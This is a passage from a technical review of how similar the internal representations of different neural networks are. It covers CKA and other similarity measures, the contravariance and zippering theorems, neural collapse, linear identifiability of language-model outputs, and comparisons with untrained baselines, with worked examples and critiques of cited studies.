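Unlike the other measures in this section, this one compares the arrangement of features instead of inputs. The scores also cover only features with a plausible match in the other model. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or blank space and kept only those that shared a keyword among their most activating tokens, which raised the scores. High similarity in the middle layers therefore means that the concepts both models have are arranged similarly, but it does not show how many concepts they share.

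*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025), which Wolfram and Schein mention, compared a small Pythia model with a small Mamba model and found that layers at similar depths tended to have more similar features. Pythia is a transformer and Mamba is not, so the result suggests that this pattern does not depend on two models having the same design.

The agreement is much weaker for individual neurons. Wu and colleagues compared each neuron with its most correlated neuron in other models and found that separate models had very different neurons, even when their layers had fairly high CKA scores. A weighted sum of many neurons in one model could often reproduce a neuron in another, so the models contain much of the same information but spread it over their neurons differently. Other work on single neurons, such as *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues,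 2024), compares models of one design trained from different random seeds, so it cannot show whether neurons match across designs.

### Published profiles for language models

The studies differ in several ways at once, so no single difference can explain all the patterns of similarity across layers. But both studies that compare every word or token on identical text report high similarity in the early layers, and both that use translations find that middle layers match.

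| Study | Models | Measure | Token position | Inputs | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | ELMo, GPT, GPT-2, BERT, XLNet | CKA, CCA-based measures | every word | Penn Treebank sentences | highest in early layers |
| Brown and colleagues | Pythia, 1 to 6.9 billion parameters | CKA | every token | the Pile | high in early layers; also substantial in the middle, except for the 2.8 billion model |
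| Cheng and colleagues | five models of about 7 billion parameters | information imbalance, CKA | last token | 20-token extracts from novels, Wikipedia and the Pile | strong agreement where intrinsic dimension peaks |
| Wolfram and Schein | 24 models, 1 to 70 billion parameters | mutual k-NN | last token | web text | flat for best-matching layers |
| Wolfram and Schein | pairs of different models | mutual k-NN | last token | English and German book passages | weak diagonal; middle layers match one another |
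| Wolfram and Schein | pairs of different models | mutual k-NN | last token | random strings | early and late layers agree; middle layers do not |
| Acevedo and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 and Llama3-8B | information imbalance | average of last 20 | the same English sentences | strong at the input and up to the middle, then one-sided |
| Acevedo and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 compared with itself | information imbalance | average of last 20 | translated sentences | peak in central layers |
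| Jalouzot and colleagues | 43 models, 0.1 to 14 billion parameters | linguistic signatures | last token | generated sentences | similar paths within families; no single shared curve |
| Lan and colleagues | pairs of Pythia, Gemma and Llama models | SVCCA and RSA on sparse features | all tokens, to pair the features | text samples | high between middle layers |

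## The view that the task forces agreement from the output

Huh and colleagues argue that demanding training leaves networks fewer ways to differ. In research on the brain, Cao and Yamins informally proposed a closely related idea in 2024. They called it the contravariance principle, because the variety of solutions shrinks as the task gets harder. Training applies this pressure at the output, where it compares the network's answer with the correct one, so the agreement might start there and spread backwards.

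In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn the principle into theorems. They mainly want to explain why networks trained on hard tasks come to resemble the brain, but the theorems apply to any two networks of a suitable kind.

### From linear agreement to matching neurons

Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a non-linear step such as ReLU. Yamins and Nayebi compare the sums. They call two layers "weakly aligned" if a linear map, plus a constant shift, turns one network's sums into the other's for every input. The layers are "strongly aligned" if each neuron's sum in one network equals a neuron's sum in the other, apart from rescaling.

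Weak alignment normally permits much more than strong alignment. Suppose that the neurons in network A compute two quantities, p and q, and those in network B compute p + q and p − q. The layers are weakly aligned, but no neuron in A matches one in B. ReLU then changes the picture:

| A before ReLU (p, q) | A after ReLU | B before ReLU | B after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
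| (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, −2) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

After ReLU, B has the same activations for the second and third inputs, while A still separates them, so no linear map can recover A's activations from B's. More generally, each ReLU neuron bends the network's response where the neuron's sum crosses zero, and an invertible linear map can't remove or create a bend. If two networks are weakly aligned at one layer and again at the next, their bends must be in the same places, so their neurons must match.

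This argument covers only neurons whose bends affect the result. A ReLU neuron is "used" if its sum is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and if the next layer gives it a non-zero weight. Yamins and Nayebi measure the difficulty of a task by the number of used neurons it requires. For a given layer, m is the smallest number with which any network of the same general design can reach a given loss. If network A reaches that loss, has d neurons in the layer, and is weakly aligned with B there and at the next layer, then

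share of A's neurons with a match in B ≥ m / d

If a task needs 80 of a layer's 100 neurons, at least 80 per cent of them must match across networks, but this minimum falls to 5 per cent if the task needs only 5.

Yamins and Nayebi do not estimate m for any real network, but they argue that m/d is probably not tiny, because language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that the extra neurons are useful. They also cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who found that harder tasks made the dynamics of recurrent networks more similar across random seeds, even though the weights became less similar.

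This view explains the effect of width less easily. If m stays the same, widening a layer lowers the guaranteed minimum similarity, m/d, yet Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks were more alike. Both can be true because similarity can exceed the minimum, and a wider network may also reach a lower loss, which can raise m. But task difficulty is probably not the only thing that makes wide networks similar.

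### Zippering

The bound on matching neurons assumes weak alignment at two neighbouring layers. A further theorem shows that weak alignment at the last layer being compared is enough for the neurons to match in every earlier layer. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering.

The proof works backwards from the last layer, whose sums are weighted combinations of the previous layer's neurons after the non-linear step. If both networks produce the same sums, apart from a linear map, and neither has redundant neurons, then essentially only one set of neurons could have produced those sums, so the neurons in the previous layer must match. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier layer in turn.

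This requires several assumptions:

- The networks alternate linear steps with ReLU or with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Transformers need separate theorems.
- The last layers are weakly aligned, either exactly or with a small error.
- Every layer is minimal, meaning roughly that no neuron duplicates another and that groups of neurons do not cancel out.
- The weights are not in an exceptional set for which the proof fails. For example, someone could insert a block of layers that merely returns its own input, and put it at different depths in the two networks. Such cases would have zero probability if weights were spread evenly over all possible values. Training does not spread them evenly, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it favours the exceptions.
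- For the approximate version, no layer may flatten any direction completely, because a mismatch in that direction would then be invisible from the next layer.

In the approximate version, let e be the error that remains at the last layer after the best linear map, and let θ be how closely two neurons must agree to count as a match (1 is perfect). For each layer, L limits how much the error can grow in going one step back. Then, for an earlier layer with d neurons,

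share of matched neurons ≥ 1 − e² × (product of the L² values) / ((1 − θ)² × d)

With the invented values e = 0.1, θ = 0.9, d = 100 and L = 2 throughout, at least 96 per cent of neurons match one layer back, 84 per cent two layers back and 36 per cent three layers back. Four layers back, the bound is below zero, so it guarantees no matches. Yamins and Nayebi do not calculate L for any standard design.

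### The predicted profile and the observed ones

Under the exact theorem, similarity is at its maximum at every layer. Under the approximate theorem, the guarantee is strongest just before the output and weakens towards the input whenever L is greater than 1. Published profiles for image networks mostly show the opposite trend, with similarity decreasing towards the output.

High similarity in early layers is consistent with the theory, which sets only a minimum and so allows extra agreement from other sources, such as the shared inputs. Low similarity in deep layers, such as Kapoor and colleagues' low scores for one-to-one matching, is a bigger problem. Yamins and Nayebi count these results as support because the scores are above chance, but the theorem guarantees much higher similarity when its conditions hold and the final error is small. In these classifiers, either some condition fails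 or the error is too large for the bound to be informative. The timing also fits the theory poorly, since most of the alignment appears in the first epoch, long before the networks perform at their best.

Some of the decline may depend on where in the layer researchers measure the activations. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Yamins, Nayebi and four colleagues, 2025) compared AlexNet-like networks trained from different seeds. At every layer, the sums before the non-linear step were close to linearly aligned across networks. The values after the step were only moderately similar, especially in the middle layers, but the next layer's sums were closely aligned again. Similarity therefore falls and rises repeatedly with depth when a profile includes both measurements.

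Zippering predicts the near-linear agreement found at every depth. But if the neurons in these networks matched one to one, applying the networks' softplus activation to both would preserve the match. The drop in agreement after each softplus step therefore suggests that the neurons match only partly.

For transformers, the theory separates the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result, from the calculations inside the layers. Linear agreement should spread backwards through the residual stream, but single neurons should match only inside the layers. Yamins and Nayebi think this may be why Kapoor and colleagues, who looked at the residual stream, found no matching neurons in vision transformers. This part of the theory does not require similarity to decline with depth in language models, and the flat profiles for Pythia copies and for Wolfram and Schein's best-matching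 layers fit it fairly well. Wolfram and Schein's evidence is indirect, though, because they measured only which texts are nearest neighbours, and a linear map can change those. CKA has a similar limitation, since duplicating a neuron many times changes the score but not whether a linear map exists.

### A small rise at the end

Where similarity falls with depth, it sometimes rises again near the output, as it did in the penultimate layer of Mehrer and colleagues' AlexNet copies. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) reports a smaller rise across several network designs.

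They took photographs that a network assigned to one category, cut them into patches, and split each layer's activations on the patches into ten "concepts". One concept might respond to a blue jay's tail and another to the sky behind it. They matched each concept to the one in the other network whose strength across the same patches correlated with it best, then averaged these correlations.

Kondapaneni and colleagues compared four pairs of networks: two ResNets of different sizes, two vision transformers of different sizes, a ResNet and a vision transformer, and two transformers first trained without labels by different methods (DINO and MAE). In all four pairs, similarity was highest in the early layers, declined gradually, and rose slightly at the end. They suggest that networks organise information more similarly as they get closer to a decision.

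The rise is small, and some of it may come from the method. The best correlation is a noisy underestimate of how much two layers share, because one network may combine features that the other keeps separate. Kondapaneni and colleagues also mention earlier work that found the last layer better suited to extracting concepts. This could raise the score there even if the networks are no more alike.

### How labels alone can force agreement

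Classifiers can also agree near the output because they have learned the same labels. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reports experiments with three families of networks on seven image collections, in which training continued long after the networks had almost stopped making errors on the training images. In the last layer before the output, the representations of images in the same category gradually collapsed onto their average. Measured from their common centre, these category averages approached equal lengths and had nearly equal angles between them. With C categories, the cosine of each angle approached −1/(C − 1), which corresponds to the widest angle possible for C equally spaced directions.

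For three categories the cosine is −1/2, so the averages form an equilateral triangle. Take two photographs each of cats, dogs and trucks, and suppose that two networks have collapsed completely. In network A, every photograph is at distance 1 from the centre. Network B's triangle is twice as large and points in another direction. The dot products are:

| Pair of photographs | Number of entries in the 6×6 matrix | A | B |
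|---|---|---|---|
| Same category (including a photograph with itself) | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| Different categories | 24 | −0.5 | −2 |

The products of corresponding entries add up to 12 × 4 + 24 × 1 = 72. A's squared entries add up to 18 and B's to 288, and √(18 × 288) is also 72, so CKA is 1.

This calculation doesn't use the networks' designs, starting weights or visual features. The score would be 1 even if network A recognised trucks by their wheels and network B by the road underneath. It would also be 1 if both networks had memorised the same random labels and collapsed in the same way. High CKA in the last layer of two classifiers is therefore weak evidence that they process images in similar ways.

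Two networks could have a CKA close to 1 but a low mutual k-NN score if each category has many more than k photographs. Within a collapsed category, a photograph's nearest neighbors depend on tiny leftover differences, and the labels don't force those differences to match across networks.

Real profiles usually show only part of this effect. Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on training images, with equal numbers in each category, whereas similarity studies often use new images, which stay more spread out. Mehrer and colleagues' networks had clearly not collapsed completely on the test images. In a perfectly symmetrical arrangement, all distances between category averages are equal and there is no pattern to correlate, so the 88 per cent consistency they found for category averages must come from departures from symmetry, such as cats lying closer to dogs than to trucks.

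Collapse also doesn't directly explain the rise that Kondapaneni and colleagues found. They correlated concepts within one category at a time, and complete collapse would leave no differences within a category. The labels could still contribute to the rise if the last layers treat a patch of sky and a patch of feathers as evidence for different categories.

### The same images with different objectives

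If the late agreement comes from a shared task, it should disappear when the tasks differ. Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* using ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. They trained three with category labels and three with SimCLR, a label-free method that teaches a network to recognise altered versions of the same image and tell them apart from other images.

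CKA between the supervised and SimCLR networks was high through the intermediate layers, then fell rapidly in the last group of blocks, where each kind of network was fitting its own objective. Grigg and colleagues compared each layer with a representation that places every image at its category's position. Similarity to this representation increased with depth in both kinds of network, but it rose sharply in the last blocks only with supervised training. Only the SimCLR networks became much less sensitive to alterations of the image.

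So the objective strongly affects the last few layers, but it doesn't explain the agreement in the middle layers, where networks with different objectives were still similar. Part of the reason may be that the objectives overlap, because learning to ignore SimCLR's alterations also partly separates the categories. The two groups of networks also reached these similar representations in different ways. Beyond the first layers, what each block added to the running total differed considerably between the groups, although the totals remained similar.

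Other comparisons give mostly similar results. Using CKA, *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) also found larger differences between SimCLR and supervised networks than between networks that differed only in random seed. *Assessing the State of Self-Supervised Human Activity Recognition using Wearables* (2022) found that networks trained with and without labels to recognise activities from body-worn sensors were similar in early layers and diverged in later ones.

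Changing the objective doesn't always affect similarity this much. *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (2022) compared several methods that use no labels and found that networks trained with different methods were about as similar as networks from two runs of the same method. An earlier study found low CKA between such methods, so the question is not settled.

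### When equal outputs fix the last layer of a language model

A language model can't collapse its texts into a few categories in the same way, because many different next tokens may be plausible. But Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove a theorem about how far a model's predictions determine its final representation. The theorem covers models that give each token y a vector g(y) and each text x a final representation f(x), and that make the probability of y after x proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). Most language models have this form.

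For two tokens a and b, dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives

log [p(a|x) / p(b|x)] = (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x)

If a second model gives the same probabilities, its vectors must give the same value on the right-hand side. Each pair of tokens then gives one linear equation relating the two models' representations. If the representations have M dimensions and M of these equations are independent, one can solve for the second model's representation, which is an invertible linear map of the first's.

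Suppose two models share three tokens and use two-dimensional representations. The first model's token vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and it represents some text as (2, 3). The log-ratios of the second and third tokens' probabilities to the first token's are then 2 and 3. The second model's token vectors are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). To give the same ratios, its representation (u, v) must satisfy 2u = 2 and u + v = 3, so it is (1, 2). In general, if the first model represents a text as (x, y), the second must represent it as (x/2, y − x/2).

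The theorem requires at least one more distinct token than the last representation has dimensions, so that there are enough equations. GPT-2 meets this condition because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. A CIFAR-10 classifier, with ten categories, meets it only if its last representation has nine dimensions or fewer. Both models must also have the same number of dimensions, and the theorem applies only to the last layer.

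Making the same predictions also doesn't guarantee a high CKA. If one model's token vectors are ten times longer in one dimension, its text representations can be ten times shorter in that dimension without changing the predictions. If the representations have two uncorrelated dimensions that originally had equal variance, this lowers CKA from 1 to 0.71. The prediction loss is the same for both versions. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that, for a simple linear autoencoder, the training procedure determines which version the network learns, although experiments on networks outside the theorem's conditions contradicted several of its predictions.

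Roeder and colleagues tested the idea on four sizes of GPT-2 with about 2,000 sentences. They used SVCCA, which largely ignores such stretching, and found much higher correlations in the last layer than in three earlier ones. Some other studies of language models report the opposite, a drop in similarity in the late layers. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these GPT-2 models because they differ in width and in their predictions, so the result suggests that its conclusion may hold approximately even when its conditions aren't fully met.

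### Why nearly equal outputs may not be enough

Separately trained models never have exactly equal outputs, so in practice it matters whether nearly equal outputs force the models' representations to be similar. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that in general they do not. The paper measures the difference between two models' predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. Training in effect reduces the KL divergence between the model and the data.

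The problem is with unlikely outputs. Suppose one model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9998, 0.00019 and 0.00001, and another swaps the last two. The KL divergence between the models is only about 0.0005. But the log-ratio of the last two tokens' probabilities is 2.9 in one model and −2.9 in the other, and the log-ratios determine the representation.

Nielsen and colleagues use this to build pairs of models with their clusters of inputs in a different order. As they lengthen the token vectors, both models become more confident and the KL divergence shrinks, but the representations do not move:

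| Length of token vectors | KL divergence | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

They also found reordered clusters in trained networks. Two ResNet18 classifiers had nearly the same test loss on CIFAR-10 (1.19 and 1.18), but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other placed them between cars and horses. Their mean CCA was 0.55. But their predictions also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so this example only shows that equally good networks can differ and doesn't extend to networks with nearly identical predictions.

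The classifiers also had only two dimensions in their last layer, where ten categories have to line up around a circle and many orders work. The symmetrical arrangement that Papyan and colleagues observed needs nine dimensions. In that arrangement, swapping any two categories reflects the whole arrangement, and CCA and CKA ignore reflections. A wider last layer may therefore remove this source of disagreement. Nielsen and colleagues also found, using artificial data, that wider networks had more similar predictions and representations, although they varied only the width of the hidden layers and kept the last layer at two dimensions.

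A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), instead compares logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities. If two models' logits are close enough, their final representations must be close to linearly related. A small KL divergence guarantees close logits only if every output has a probability of at least some positive τ. Even then, the squared distance between the logits can be up to 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

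The difference matters when one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's predictions by KL divergence could lose information that a linear classifier could read from the teacher's representation. Students trained to match the teacher's logits kept more of that information.

Ordinary training may still avoid the worst cases. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) allows for a set amount of error and finds that existing pretrained models learn nearly the same representations, up to a simple transformation. But zippering starts from linear agreement at the last layer, which a low loss alone doesn't guarantee. The difficulty of the task is therefore not enough to show that all the earlier layers must agree.

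## Whether the shape survives comparison with untrained networks

Two trained networks can have a high similarity score because of what they learned, because they received the same inputs, or by chance. Each baseline controls for only some of these causes.

The shuffled baseline controls for the least, because reordering the inputs of one network breaks every relation between the two representations, including the part forced by the inputs. A score above this baseline therefore shows that the representations are related, but not why, and two untrained networks can pass this test as easily as two trained ones. For the invented layers X and Y, CKA is 0.94 with the correct pairing and averages 0.51 over all 24 ways of pairing the four inputs.

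The untrained baseline uses the same inputs, architectures and similarity measure, so the networks differ only in whether they were trained. If trained networks score higher than untrained ones at some depth, the extra similarity requires training. It may still come from the statistics of the inputs rather than the task, as in the first layers of the networks that Chowers and Weiss trained on random labels.

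A trained score below the untrained baseline is harder to interpret. Untrained language models might agree because they group texts by shared words, while trained ones agree because they group them by meaning. The trained score could then be lower even if all of the trained models' agreement came from training. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one therefore doesn't measure how much similarity the models learned.

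Regressing out the similarity of the inputs doesn't require untrained networks. However, it doesn't remove similarity forced by the inputs unless that similarity is proportional to the similarity of the raw inputs, and it discards anything the networks learned that resembles the raw inputs.

### Why untrained networks agree

Individual neurons in two randomly initialised networks have nothing in common, but the similarity between inputs is a sum over all the neurons in a layer, so in a wide layer the random differences between neurons average out.

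Take a layer of ReLU neurons whose weights are independent random draws centred on zero, and two inputs of equal length with correlation ρ (here, the cosine of the angle between them). Each neuron computes one weighted sum per input. Across neurons, these pairs of sums also have correlation ρ. The similarity of the two inputs after the layer is the average product of their activations, which approaches a fixed value as the number of neurons grows, just as the share of heads approaches a half over many coin tosses. If an input's similarity to itself is set to 1, the value is

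new ρ = [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)] / π

For two inputs with a correlation of 0, this gives 1/π, or about 0.32. Putting 0.32 back into the formula gives 0.49 after the second layer. The inputs become more alike because ReLU leaves no negative activations, so the products of their activations can't cancel out.

| | Unrelated inputs | Moderately similar inputs | Very similar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
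| Raw inputs | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| After layer 1 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| After layer 2 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| After layer 3 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

This formula for the similarity of two inputs is called a kernel. It contains no weights, so all sufficiently wide random networks of one design share the same kernel. Their similarity matrices are identical, and CKA between them is therefore 1 at every layer. Convolutional networks and transformers have more complicated kernels, but the same averaging applies. Different designs have different kernels, but those kernels can still agree closely if both designs keep similar inputs similar.

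This argument predicts a flat depth profile for very wide untrained networks, but real layers have finite width. The similarity that the first layer gives two unrelated inputs has a typical error of about 0.95 divided by the square root of the number of neurons, which is 0.12 for 64 neurons and 0.015 for 4,000. These errors differ between networks and build up from layer to layer, while the real differences between pairs of inputs shrink. In the table, the gap in similarity between the very similar and the unrelated inputs falls from 0.90 to 0.32 in three layers. Similarity between narrow untrained networks should therefore start high and fall with depth, as it usually does between trained image networks.

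### Regressing out the similarity of the inputs

Cui and colleagues subtract a multiple α of the raw inputs' similarity matrix K⁰ from each layer's similarity matrix K. They find α by ordinary regression over all pairs of inputs:

α = Σ KᵢⱼK⁰ᵢⱼ / Σ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)²

CKA requires matrices without negative eigenvalues, but the remainder, dK = K − αK⁰, can have some. The deconfounded score, dCKA, is therefore computed after removing the negative part of dK and rescaling the rest. The RSA version, dRSA, doesn't need this step because it starts from squared distances and uses a rank correlation. Rotating a representation or scaling it as a whole still leaves both scores unchanged.

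Suppose the raw inputs behind layers X and Y were single numbers, 2 for A, B and C and −6 for D. X's neuron 1 and Y's neuron 2 copy these numbers. α is 1 for both layers, and the subtraction removes exactly the contribution of the copying neuron. What remains comes from X's neuron 2 and Y's neuron 1, whose correlation is −0.5, so dCKA is 0.25, down from a CKA of 0.94. If the two networks had instead learned to pick out D for some useful purpose, the correction would have removed that similarity as well.

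Cui and colleagues first illustrate the problem on the first layer of ResNet-18, using 20 CIFAR-10 images. They made one pair of random networks by adding noise to every weight of a network trained on ImageNet. The other pair was the ImageNet network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

| Pair | CKA | dCKA |
|---|---|---|
| Two random networks | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned networks | 0.95 | 0.72 |

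Plain CKA gives the random pair a higher similarity score, and the correction reverses the order. However, the example is small, and the fine-tuned network started from the pretrained one's weights, so their score of 0.95 doesn't show how similar separately trained networks are.

In their larger test, they trained 50 ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and compared each with the ImageNet network at eight successive blocks. They also compared 50 random networks with one another, and counted a trained pair as detected if its similarity was above the 95 per cent range of the random pairs. They made the random networks either by adding very large noise to the ImageNet network's weights or by shuffling those weights within each layer. Each cell below shows the percentage of trained pairs detected against the noise baseline, followed by the percentage detected against the shuffled baseline.

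| Block | CKA | dCKA | RSA | dRSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 18 / 88 | 100 / 100 |
| 2 | 94 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 28 | 100 / 100 |
| 3 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 8 |
| 4 | 0 / 28 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 7 and 8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The correction extends CKA's detection from the first two or three blocks to the first four, but every measure fails in the deeper blocks. In the last three blocks, the trained pairs scored well below the random ones. Similarity between trained networks therefore falls even more steeply than the raw scores suggest, from above that of random pairs to below it.

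Cui and colleagues suggest that the deep layers differ because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different categories. That is plausible, but if the random networks share a kernel, their similarity is also a high baseline to exceed. The baseline also varies with how it is constructed. In block 3, plain CKA detects every trained pair when the baseline is shuffled weights, but none when it is noise.

### Why a linear correction is not enough

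The random pair's dCKA of 0.43 is well above zero, although neither network had any intact learned features. The ReLU formula suggests one reason. After one layer, a raw correlation of 0 becomes 0.32, and a correlation of 1 stays at 1. A straight line between those points would turn 0.5 into 0.66, but the formula gives 0.61. A linear correction can't remove this curve, which is the same for all wide random networks of one design. Since CKA ignores overall scale, two small remainders left by the correction can score as highly as two large ones.

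The bend also grows with depth, relative to the remaining range. At a raw correlation of 0.5, the gap between the curve and the straight line is 7 per cent of that range after one layer and 16 per cent after three, so subtracting pixel similarity should work best in the first layers.

To check for such curvature, Cui and colleagues added the square and higher powers of the input similarity to the regression for a trained ResNet-18. The added terms explained little more of the layers' similarity matrices, with only a marginal improvement in the deepest layers. But even a small unexplained part can matter if two networks share it.

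Cui and colleagues also tried regressing out the similarity matrix of the previous layer instead of the raw inputs. Against the shuffled weights, this raised detection by CKA from 4 to 78 per cent in block 5, but detection reached only 12 per cent in block 8. Against the noise baseline, it lowered detection in block 4 from 100 to 42 per cent. This version removes whatever a layer has inherited from the one below, and they accept that it eventually loses the information about what the networks do.

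The basic correction does seem to help with text. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian sentences and measured how much its layers changed. One would expect languages further from English to change the model more, so closeness to English should correlate positively with similarity to the original model. The rank correlation was −0.36 with CKA and 0.92 with dCKA. This is limited evidence because it covers only four languages, and it concerns copies of one model.

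### Language models before and after the decision

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones. They studied 16 instruction-tuned models from 8 families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Most of the results come from the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs. The inputs were 800 problems, 200 each from four datasets: mathematical word problems (GSM8K), school science questions (ARC-Challenge), questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and everyday descriptions to complete (HellaSwag). They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and compared them using CKA and mutual k-NN (k = 5).

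| Comparison | CKA | Mutual k-NN |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained models with each other | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained models with each other | 0.612 | 0.435 |

Usama and Chang divided each trained model into two stages at a decision point. To find this point, they trained a probe at every layer to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and took the first layer where the probe did better than chance. CKA was 0.875 before the decision point and 0.274 after it, and the difference was more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 model pairs. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the difference from 0.60 to 0.52.

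Similarity was also higher on harder problems. For the 201 problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved, CKA was 0.897 and neighbour overlap was 0.645. For the 224 that at least 10 solved, the scores were 0.830 and 0.584. Adding the two largest models barely changed the difference in CKA (0.901 against 0.839). The difference was larger among four models without instruction tuning, where CKA was 0.962 for problems that none of them solved and 0.827 for those that all four solved.

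On a common scale of 20 layers, the difference in similarity between hard and easy problems was absent in the first 8 layers, where similarity was high for all problems. It appeared in layers 9 to 14 and peaked at 0.189 in layer 18. The difference was 0.110 for science, 0.084 for misconceptions and a negligible 0.007 for everyday descriptions. It was reversed in mathematics, where similarity was 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they call this a post-hoc explanation.

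The proposed explanation for the other subjects involves attention, in which a transformer takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. In six models, attention tended to be spread more evenly on harder problems, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in size. Evenly spread attention averages over the whole prompt, which any two models do in much the same way regardless of what they have learned. This would make trained models behave more like untrained ones on hard problems. However, the spread was measured by entropy, which also rises with prompt length. Perfectly even attention has an entropy of 3.9 over 50 tokens and 5.3 over 200, so part of the correlation may arise because harder problems are longer.

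Finally, Usama and Chang tested whether models share information about whether an answer will be correct. A probe trained on one model was right 66 per cent of the time when predicting whether another model would answer correctly, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probe used changed 1.5 per cent of answers, or 5.5 per cent in a larger test. They conclude that the models share this information but that it hardly affects their answers. However, the probe beat guessing by only about 3 percentage points, so the models may not share much of this information.

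From this they infer that language models encode their inputs in similar ways but reason differently. In their view, the shared transformer design makes models similar at the start, and learning makes them less so.

### Checking the untrained score

The small sample might explain the untrained models' high score of 0.864, because CKA between unrelated representations rises when there are few inputs and activations vary in many directions. These models have roughly 1,500 to 5,000 neurons per layer and were compared on only 800 inputs. In the worst case, where activations vary equally in every direction, two unrelated layers of 4,096 neurons would score about 0.84. But real activations usually vary mostly along a few directions. If they varied equally along just 20, unrelated layers would score only about 0.03.

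Usama and Chang recomputed their scores on random subsets of the problems and report a variance in CKA below 0.008. This doesn't settle whether sample size inflates the scores, because a variance of 0.008 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.09. In the worst case, halving the sample to 400 problems would raise the chance score by less than that, from 0.84 to 0.91.

Neighbour overlap is easier to interpret because it has almost no such inflation. Two sets of 5 neighbours drawn at random from the other 799 problems would overlap by 0.6 per cent on average. The untrained models' neighbours overlapped by 59 per cent, so their representations are related.

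Differences in style and layout between the four collections of problems explain some of this agreement. Even a random network can probably distinguish a mathematical word problem from a description of someone washing a car. *Dogs aren't Cars*, a study of image networks, finds that when inputs span many categories, CKA reflects agreement about the categories much more than agreement about individual inputs. This could raise CKA considerably here. But if each model's neighbours were random problems from the same collection, overlap would be only 2.5 per cent, so the untrained models must also agree on which problems within a collection are similar.

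The most likely reason is that some problems share words. In an untrained transformer the attention weights are nearly equal, so the last position receives something close to an average of all the tokens in the prompt. Problems with many words in common then get similar representations, as they do with averaged token embeddings. Two problems that share phrases will share tokens under almost any tokenizer. Prompt length may contribute too, because an average of many random vectors tends to have a smaller norm than an average of a few.

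Sample size undermines one of the smaller findings. Usama and Chang describe the CKA of 0.912 on the five problems that every model solved as the end of a U-shaped curve, but with five inputs, unrelated wide layers can score nearly 1. The main comparison between hard and easy problems is safer, since 201 and 224 inputs would have almost the same chance score.

### The score of zero at the embedding layer

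Trained models had a CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer, 0.944 in the middle layers and 0.917 in the deep layers. Usama and Chang attribute the zero to the models' different vocabularies and conclude that similarity emerges through learned transformations.

Different vocabularies are unlikely to give a CKA of exactly zero, because linear CKA can't be negative and even unrelated representations normally score somewhat above zero. Four of the 14 models are also from the Qwen-2.5 family and share a tokenizer. If the prompts ended in various tokens, two Qwen models would group the prompts identically at the embedding layer and score well above zero.

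The zero would make sense if every prompt ended in the same token, such as the one that marks where the model's reply begins. Each model would then have the same embedding for all 800 problems, and subtracting the mean would leave only zeros. CKA would be 0 divided by 0, which programs often report as 0. Usama and Chang don't state how their prompts end, so this is an inference, but it fits the result better than their explanation does. If it is right, the zero doesn't measure how similar the embeddings are, and the sharp rise from the embedding to the middle layers would reflect only that the last position begins to receive information from the rest of the prompt.

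The conclusion about learned transformations also conflicts with their own baseline, because untrained models reach 0.864 without learning anything.

### Whether learning drives models apart

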